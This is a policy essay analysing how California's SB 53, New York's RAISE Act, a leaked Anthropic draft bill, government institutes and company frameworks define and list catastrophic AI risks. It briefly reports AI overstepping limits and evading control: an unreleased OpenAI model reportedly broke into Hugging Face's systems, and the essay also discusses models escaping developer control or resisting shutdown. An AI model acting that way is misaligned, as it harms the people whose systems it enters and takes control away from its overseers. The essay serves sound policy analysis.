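California's act groups harms by requiring that they arise from a "single incident", a phrase it doesn't define. *SB 53* (September 2025), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, applies this condition to casualties as well as damage.

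Finally, the incident must involve the model doing something on a short list:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

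SB 53 combines a severity threshold with a list of hazards, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If a gang uses a model to write ransomware, directs the attack itself and shuts down a hospital network, killing 60 patients, the attack does not fit the cyberattack clause. The list does cover terrorists who get a model's advice on nerve gas.

There are also three exceptions. Information that a model provides does not count if it is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. If a model gathers facts scattered across a hundred papers into one usable recipe, the form may be new, but a developer could argue that every fact in it was already public. Lawful activity by the federal government is exempt, so a lawful military operation could kill thousands of people with a model's help and not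 count. Harm from a model combined with other software is also exempt if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### From 100 people to 50

In early July 2025, SB 53's casualty threshold was 100 people. The *SB 53* analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (July 2025) shows the change to 50 in a marked-up copy of the bill.

That analysis explains several other amendments at length, such as a revenue test to spare small companies and a requirement that developers say whether they can shut down their models. The new casualty figure is listed under "various clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although halving a casualty threshold isn't obviously a cleanup, and the committee's explanation of the amendments gives no reason for it. The summary at the front of the same document still gives the old figure of 100.

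The lower number broadened the law, but other edits narrowed it. The July bill added together harms from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and by September only the single incident remained. The July list included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have covered the ransomware gang. The July bill also covered crimes that a model committed with "limited human intervention", while the final law requires no meaningful human intervention.

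According to the committee's September analysis, the legislature narrowed the bill in these months to address opponents' concerns. It refined the definitions, added exceptions, removed independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis still justifies the list partly on the grounds that a frontier model can write the code for a virus or other malware, but under the enacted wording, writing that code for a human attacker is not enough to fall within the list.

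Over the summer, SB 53 became stricter on chemical and biological attacks, at least in theory, but weaker on cyberattacks and fraud because of its wording about human supervision and single incidents. Someone who followed only the headline number would have missed the weakening.

### Five cases

Five hypothetical cases show which clause determines whether a harm is covered. Each case assumes that a frontier model materially contributed to harm that its developer could have foreseen.

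| Case | Over the size limit? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack, 60 seriously injured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same attack, 40 casualties | No | Yes | Yes | Not on this outcome alone |
| One million separate $2,000 frauds | Only if added together | No | Only if the model acts unsupervised | No |
| Medical error by a model, 60 deaths | Yes | Probably | No | No |
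| Self-harm by 100 separate chatbot users | Only if added together | No | No | No |

In the first case nobody dies, but the 60 serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold. The developer's lawyer would have to dispute other wording, and might argue that the model's help was not "expert-level" or that the attackers could have found much the same instructions in a library.

An attack that causes 40 casualties falls below the threshold of 50, so the definition does not cover it unless it also causes more than $1 billion in damage. This is the only one of the five cases whose outcome depends on the casualty threshold.

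The frauds cost $2 billion in total, twice the financial threshold, and theft by false pretense is on the list. The final law still doesn't cover them because they are separate incidents. If criminals run the scheme and use the model to write their messages, the frauds are also excluded because the model isn't acting unsupervised. The July version might well have covered them, since a million frauds by one gang look like a single scheme, and a model that writes and sends the messages by itself may need only limited human help. Under the final law, a prosecutor could still argue that one model's unsupervised fraud campaign is a single incident. The text doesn't rule that out, but the deletion of the earlier wording makes the argument harder.

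The medical error is the most surprising exclusion. Suppose a model that sets drug doses for a hospital misreads a unit of measurement, and 60 patients die overnight. The harm is large, sudden and easy to count, and any safety engineer would call it a safety failure. But it involves no weapon and no loss of control over the model. The act lists murder but not manslaughter, the usual charge for a careless killing, so an unintended error does not qualify however many people it kills. If the model had deliberately poisoned the patients while unsupervised, the deaths would probably count.

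The 100 chatbot users fall outside the definition because their injuries happen separately and because a conversation that encourages self-harm does not clearly match any of the listed conduct. A family's lawyer might trace all 100 cases to one faulty update and call the update a single incident. That would solve the first problem, but the family would still need to show that the model's conduct was on the list, which includes murder and assault.

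SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so the hospital's patients and the chatbot's users still have whatever protection those laws give them against the excluded harms.

### Catastrophic risk without victims

All five cases describe harm that has already happened, whereas the definition is about risk. The number 50 applies to a possible future incident, so a developer has to estimate how bad that incident could be.

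The attackers in the 40-casualty example may have struck a half-empty station on a Sunday morning. If the same instructions could foreseeably have injured 200 people at rush hour, the model poses a catastrophic risk, even though the actual attack stayed below the limit, mainly by luck.

Under SB 53, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer's testers ask an unreleased model for help with a nerve agent, and it gives them a workable plan that no public source provides. Even if the testers lock the plan away and nobody is harmed, the developer may have discovered a foreseeable and material risk of a mass poisoning, which its published framework is supposed to address. A model that escapes its developer's control for an hour and does nothing harmful could reveal a catastrophic risk in the same way. SB 53's duty to report incidents has its own definitions,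 some of which set the threshold at a single injury.

The size test can therefore be written as a probability:

P(N > 50 or D > $1 billion) ≥ m

The act sets high thresholds for the number of people killed or seriously injured in one incident and for the property damage from that incident, but it doesn't specify the lowest probability that counts as material.

A death threshold can exclude a fault with a higher expected toll than one it includes. Suppose one fault in a model is certain to cause a single incident each year that kills exactly 40 people. It cannot pass the threshold, so it is not a catastrophic risk. Another fault has a 1% chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60. This fault may well count as a catastrophic risk, although its expected toll is 0.6 deaths a year (0.01 × 60), compared with 40 for the first.

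Forecasts of harm are rarely exact, so the choice of threshold matters less for some hazards. A developer who thinks a nerve agent could injure between five and 500 people will identify a catastrophic risk whether the threshold is 50 or 100. The exact figure matters more for hazards that can harm only a limited number of people, such as a machine that can only hurt those in the same room.

### New York, Illinois and the bill that Newsom vetoed

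California's first attempt, SB 1047, used a different threshold, which its final 2024 text called "critical harm". Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counted if they caused "mass casualties", though the bill gave no number for this. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with limited supervision counted if they caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

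Two of the five cases might have come out differently under SB 1047. The bill did not generally require the harm to come from a single incident, so a model that carried out a million frauds with little supervision could have passed the $500 million threshold. It also covered conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence, so 60 deaths from a grossly careless medical error might have counted, though deaths from an ordinary mistake would not have.

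According to the Assembly committee, SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, but not over its casualty threshold. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He seemed to want a law that covered more kinds of harm. The legislature instead responded with lighter duties for large developers and still focused on catastrophes.

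The version of New York's RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious enough crime without meaningful human intervention. The Assembly committee noted in July that the New York and California bills defined risks similarly, and at the time both used the figure of 100. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act closely follows California's definition, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

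New York also halved its casualty figure, mainly to match California's. Uniform definitions spare companies from preparing two sets of risk assessments. But they can also lead other states to adopt a number simply because it already exists, even though California's committee gave no reason for it. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the draft's definition, which is nearly identical to California's and also requires the harm to come from a single incident.

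The draft would use the definition in a new way, to decide when the government may block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to be imminent as well as foreseeable, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Novara Media adds that officials would need to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

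Independent evaluators would first assess the model, and the AI company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC. No other federal department or agency could suspend the model's development or use.

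According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The draft would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models. Hashim takes these rules to include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but it would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The states would therefore keep more power over some lesser harms than over the largest ones.

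#### The company's defence

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to know what the company's policy ideas would look like as a bill. He also said that the threshold came directly from California law and would not free companies from liability or take away the government's other tools, such as export controls.

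Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. This worry is reasonable, because a government that could stop any model on its own authority could also threaten a company it disliked. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience as the target of a "capricious executive branch". Cimino compared the court procedure with existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

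Cimino also defended the principle of letting a strong federal standard override some state laws, as Congress has done for nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. But the company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino wanted it to be clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. Cimino also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the threshold.

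EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged mistakes in December. It also reports that he had not read the legislative text and thought the team had exceeded its task.

#### The critics' case

The critics compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Both would override state frontier AI laws, but the FRONTIER Act includes standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators under the draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim still considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and AI systems that automate AI research better than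 FRONTIER's.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft would require the judge to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it alone. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. A year earlier, Encode had sponsored SB 53 and Anthropic had supported it, so both had backed the same threshold.

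They could agree on the threshold then because it had less effect in SB 53, a disclosure law, where a high threshold means a company need not write about dangers that fall below it. A high threshold in a law on blocking removes the government's power to act on those dangers, and Anthropic's draft would also have closed off other ways to act. Cimino is right that the wording came from California, but that is a weak defence of using it for a different purpose.

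The imminence condition makes the threshold much harder to meet. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus, but knows of nobody who plans to make one. The risk is foreseeable and surely material, so SB 53 would require the developer to address it in its framework, but it is not clearly imminent. By the time investigators find a plot, the plotters may have saved the model's instructions months earlier, and they would still have them after the model was blocked. A judge might treat the release itself as the imminent event, which would make the condition easier to meet, but it would be unwise to depend on that.

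Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, is broader. It proposes that government be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", which can include risks that are years from becoming imminent.

The comparison with workplace safety also supports the critics more than the company. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government block a model first and argue about it in court afterwards, and thinks a formal power to do this would be better than the improvised way the government had already acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He also notes that a workplace regulator can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The federal law on workplace emergencies has no casualty threshold. It covers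 any danger, even to a single worker, that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it.

### Why fifty?

California's committee gave a reason for focusing on extreme risks, but not for the specific threshold. It drew on a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto, which advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies already pose. For example, the committee said, a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could explain how to make a new one.

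This is a good reason to exclude information that anyone can find in a library, but it doesn't justify setting the threshold at 50 rather than 10 or 500. It also doesn't justify singling out large harms, since a model that clones a daughter's voice to rob her father also does something that a search engine could not.

Bargaining is the more realistic explanation for the thresholds. Mowshowitz calls them a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and an industry that wanted them higher. A number that gets a useful bill passed may be better than a well-argued one that does not. But later lawmakers have little reason to copy a figure that was negotiated for a different bill.

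TechSpot joked that under Anthropic's draft, 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently aren't a problem. Any numerical limit excludes cases just below it. A driver just over the speed limit is barely more dangerous than one just under it, but most people accept the rule because a speedometer makes it easy to apply. Casualties from a future attack are much harder to measure. The figure of 50 makes the law look more precise than it is, because no forecaster can tell an attack that would injure 45 people from one that would injure 55, and the words around the number, such as "material" and "serious injury", are vague.

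The two limits also have no obvious relation to each other. If 50 casualties are equivalent to $1 billion, the implied value of a casualty is $20 million. Under the previous limit of 100, it was $10 million. The July amendment therefore doubled the implied value, and the committee's explanation does not mention this. Perhaps nobody meant the two limits to be equivalent, but then each needs its own justification.

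A better way to choose a number would start from what the law does with it. For a power to block models, the basic comparison is:

block if p × S > C

Here p is the probability that the model causes the harm if nobody blocks it, S is the size of the harm, and C is the loss caused by blocking. S and C are in the same units. A fixed threshold depends only on S. It would rule out action against a model with a 90% chance of killing 40 people, even if a two-week delay would fix the fault with little loss.

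There is still a case for a minimum threshold, because officials may exaggerate p, companies may exaggerate C, and a judge who has to decide within days may prefer a simple limit to an argument about both. This case is stronger for a permanent ban than for a short pause, which suggests a low threshold for temporary orders and a higher one for permanent orders. A duty to assess and disclose risks mostly takes staff time, so a threshold well below 50 would be easier to defend there.

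Lowering SB 53's casualty threshold would not by itself bring in most of the harms the law leaves out. If the legislature cut it from 50 to 10, the definition would cover the chemical attack with 40 casualties, but not the hospital's 60 dead patients, the 100 chatbot users or the million fraud victims. In those last three cases, the list of conduct and the single-incident rule matter more than the casualty figure.

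By January 1, 2027, and every year after, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. This review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-person threshold will remain until legislators decide to revisit it themselves.

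## Lists of hazards used by public bodies and AI companies

A public institute or a company can narrow AI safety by listing the dangers it will investigate, without setting a minimum number of casualties. Its tests, staff and published results then follow from that list. California's act combines a list with a minimum size of harm, but many institutes have only a list.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, it tests the model's abilities in these areas and sends the results to a group of senior staff, who advise on whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during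 development. A danger outside the three categories triggers none of these steps, though OpenAI's other rules may cover it.

The categories also affect what outsiders learn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models, rates all three High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in self-improvement. The public gets no comparable rating for the models' effects on lonely users, because the framework has no category for such effects.

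A list of hazards also affects hiring. An institute that lists bioweapons and cyberattacks needs microbiologists and hackers, who can't easily switch to studying discrimination in lending, so the list becomes harder to change once they are hired. A company can also reorganise its staff without changing its list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

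### Britain's institute changes its name

When the UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes that promise and reports that the government later withdrew part of it.

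Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said that its work "won't change", but his department said that the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said other programmes in the department dealt with bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and another programme promotes AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

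In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, the minister put more weight on continuity. Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, though Sunak may have been describing the institute's purpose and Kyle what most of its staff did. Work by researchers already testing whether models could help to make nerve gas may not have changed in February 2025. But anyone who had expected the institute to test models for discrimination could no longer hold the government to that.

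Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had earlier asked for an "expansive" definition of safety, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been explicitly cut from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said the government had previously committed to address a range of harms through the AI Security Institute, and that it was unclear whether any plan for them remained. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

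In his letter, Kyle partly answers Birtwistle by saying where the work on bias will go. But a programme that supports inventors of fairness tools is not an equivalent replacement, because it doesn't test the newest models from the largest companies. The institute was the part of government with the access and staff to do that.

The institute's new list includes some small harms and leaves out larger ones. It covers a criminal who uses a chatbot to cheat one pensioner out of £500, but not a recruitment model that unfairly rejects 100,000 people. Kyle calls the institute's subjects "the most serious risks", which is true of engineered viruses and child abuse. Fraud is serious to a government mainly because it is so common, and discrimination could be serious for the same reason.

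The list fits a focus on crime and national security better than a ranking by severity. The letter announced a criminal misuse team that would work directly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and it named defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners. These bodies can immediately use findings about fraud or malware. Bias is also a more awkward subject for a government laboratory than nerve gas. Chemists can agree on whether a recipe would work, but a test for bias requires someone to choose between rival ideas of fairness, and a minister may not want civil servants to make that choice in public.

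The list does include one danger outside crime and ordinary security. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" if people no longer direct them, and that nobody yet knew their full extent. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 also included work on how AI influences people and on society's resilience, so some social questions remained after the renaming.

### The American centre

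In June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its institute, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre was to make voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses, and resist foreign rules that it considered a burden on American companies. Its remit left out bias and misinformation, as well as fraud and child abuse, which Britain had kept.

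The word "demonstrable" also sets a different standard of evidence from the British one. Researchers can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software by watching it do so. They have much more trouble showing that a future model would escape human control, a possibility Kyle included while admitting how uncertain it was. If the centre read the American wording strictly, it would postpone such work until the danger was easier to show. It can read the wording more broadly, since the three named risks are only examples.

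Political slant returned to the American list in one form. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one of its tests measured how often they repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Distorted political facts in a model's answers can therefore be a security matter if a rival government is behind them, though the effect on a reader who believes them may be the same whoever is responsible.

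### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

Governments also need to decide which dangers to study jointly. Ministers use the *International AI Safety Report*, which includes no original testing, as a shared account of the science. Kyle cited the 2025 edition when explaining why his institute should think about models that act without human direction.

That first full edition divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society. The malfunctions included both bias and loss of control. The wider effects included damage to privacy and the environment, copyright infringement, and the danger that many services would depend on a few companies.

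The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks". It keeps the three groups but drops the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Under malicious use, it covers scams and other crimes that use AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It also covers two kinds of malfunction, unreliable systems and loss of control, and two wider effects, on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

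This focus on the frontier of AI suits a report that grew out of the Bletchley summit, where governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. It also explains why the report keeps a voice-cloning scam against one family but mostly drops discrimination against thousands of borrowers. Voice cloning is recent, whereas lenders were using unfair models long before chatbots existed.

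Novelty is a reasonable test for a report meant to keep governments up to date, because they already have years of research and some law on older problems. But it is a poor test of importance, and it doesn't clearly separate the subjects. AI's electricity use has grown along with frontier models, so it is hard to see why effects on jobs are "emerging" and those on the environment are not. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI with a broader remit, which could cover some of the omitted subjects.

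### The European definition and the European list

The European Union defines large-scale AI risk broadly, but its list of risks that companies must always assess is much shorter. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, and fundamental rights include the right not to suffer discrimination.

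Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to change the beliefs of large populations by deception.

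Signatories to the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But each company does this search itself, and if it concludes that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, the code doesn't require the full assessment that it always requires for cyber risks.

A company framework on the website of METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, defines systemic risk in almost the same words as the Act, including large-scale harm to fundamental rights. It then names the code's four risks as its "primary risk categories". The definition is broad enough to include a biased model used by millions of employers, but a tester who starts with the four categories has no obvious place to put it.

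An earlier draft of the code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, objected in a letter to the Commission. They argued that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks under the law, and that it was undemocratic to narrow an agreed law through a voluntary code.

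The wording of the Act gives some support to the drafters' choice, since it requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Both weak and strong models discriminate, whereas a model has to be very capable before it can help someone design a new virus. The results from Ren and colleagues fit this reading, since scores on their tests of equal treatment and stereotyping had only a weak or even negative relationship with general capability.

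But the Act also mentions reach. If thousands of employers use the same leading model to screen applicants, one bias in it can shut the same person out of thousands of jobs, which no single biased manager could do. The most capable models tend to be widely used, so discrimination by them can be systemic even if capability doesn't cause it. Requiring an assessment of discrimination only for models with very many users would have been consistent with the Act.

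### How the companies define severe harm

Company frameworks came before most of these laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Legislators followed the companies in listing a few extreme hazards, and the companies now write new documents to show that they obey the laws.

OpenAI has two definitions of severe harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe, covers risks of severe harm "including" more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

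Suppose an attacker uses an OpenAI model to cause $5 billion of damage to a port. The legal document would clearly cover the risk of that attack, but the damage would be far below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. California's act counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The legal document mentions only deaths, although its use of the word "including" leaves room for serious injuries.

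Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has removed the numbers from its description of catastrophic risk. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) records that the first version, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. That version also required an AI model to have caused the devastation "directly". The July 2026 version uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with California's numerical definition in a separate document.

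Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on capability levels, which the newsletter frontierrisk describes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) says it has tried to reserve the strictest treatment for the most critical threats. In April 2026, the company added "tracked" levels in some areas.

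| Framework | Size of harm | Hazards on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
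| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | The most severe potential harms, with no number | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Severe harm, judged through capability levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |

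"Misaligned" here describes a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's 2025 framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Kasirzadeh objects that companies have never properly justified the size of their thresholds, and that a developer could argue for a higher one to put its own model in a lower risk class. Anthropic removed the number, so it no longer has to defend an arbitrary figure, but outsiders can no longer tell whether an accident that killed 500 people would count. It gives a size only for the novel weapons it worries about, whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19, which killed millions.

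OpenAI tracks a capability on its main list only if it meets five criteria, and the size of the harm is only one of them. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, it must be measurable, and the harm must exceed the size limit. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

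If a chatbot gave slightly bad advice about vaccines to millions of people, and 5,000 more of them died over ten years as a result, the number of deaths would be above OpenAI's limit. But the harm would probably fail two of the five criteria, while a terrorist attack with the same number of victims could meet all five. The chatbot's harm would probably fail one criterion because it builds up slowly and doctors and officials could still correct it, and another because websites were already spreading similar advice in 2021.

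There are good reasons to prepare for harms that nobody can correct afterwards. The criterion about immediate harm is harder to defend, because a slow harm may be just as large, and people may take years to notice it. OpenAI's list leaves out some very large harms as well as lesser ones.

### Persuasion leaves one list and joins others

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, treated persuasion as a tracked danger, but the April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said the risks of persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion, and that many of them needed solutions at the level of society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of people who misuse its products.

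Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the update. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or get around safeguards, while others had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz concentrated on persuasion. He accepted that society would have to respond to many forms of it, but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that the company had earlier described the Critical level as a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could help its user take over a company or a government, and a warning label on AI-generated videos seems unlikely to be enough.

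OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet its five criteria, but it doesn't say which of them persuasion fails. The company introduced those criteria in the same update that removed persuasion.

Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its list of hazards five months after OpenAI had dropped much the same danger from its own. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this, including some with human participants.

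The European code had made manipulation one of its four compulsory risks that July, so OpenAI's legal framework of 2026 includes it, but in less depth than the others. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no capability levels for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

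This argument has some force, because each message in a political influence campaign may look innocent, and investigators may recognise the campaign only when they see hundreds of accounts working together. But monitoring finds misuse after it has begun, and it works only on models that the company still controls. OpenAI could also test new models with human volunteers, which could warn it earlier that a model was unusually persuasive. The code has at least made OpenAI write down the risk again, after the company chose to leave it out of its own framework.

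In 2025 OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to its "Research Categories", the dangers it studies without yet tracking them in every release. It did so partly because the risk was hard to measure, not because it was too small. The company thought nuclear risks were likely to be "of substantially greater severity", but much of the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is secret, so OpenAI could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It continues to train its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons.

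### Turning a definition into a test

Nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly. Kasirzadeh compares company frameworks with the statistical models that social scientists use for things they cannot observe, such as the chance that a prisoner will reoffend. A company tests what an AI model can do and infers from the results how dangerous it is. The inference can go wrong because the tests measure the wrong thing, or because two assessors would judge the same results differently.

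OpenAI had to make such an inference about its model Astra in the summer of 2026. Under its framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

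OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in the next few weeks of testing. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score alone was not enough. It set only a lower limit on Astra's ability, since a better model could not have scored higher. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data. The threshold concerns unknown flaws, so a test of known ones would have been indirect evidence even if Astra had not seen any answers.

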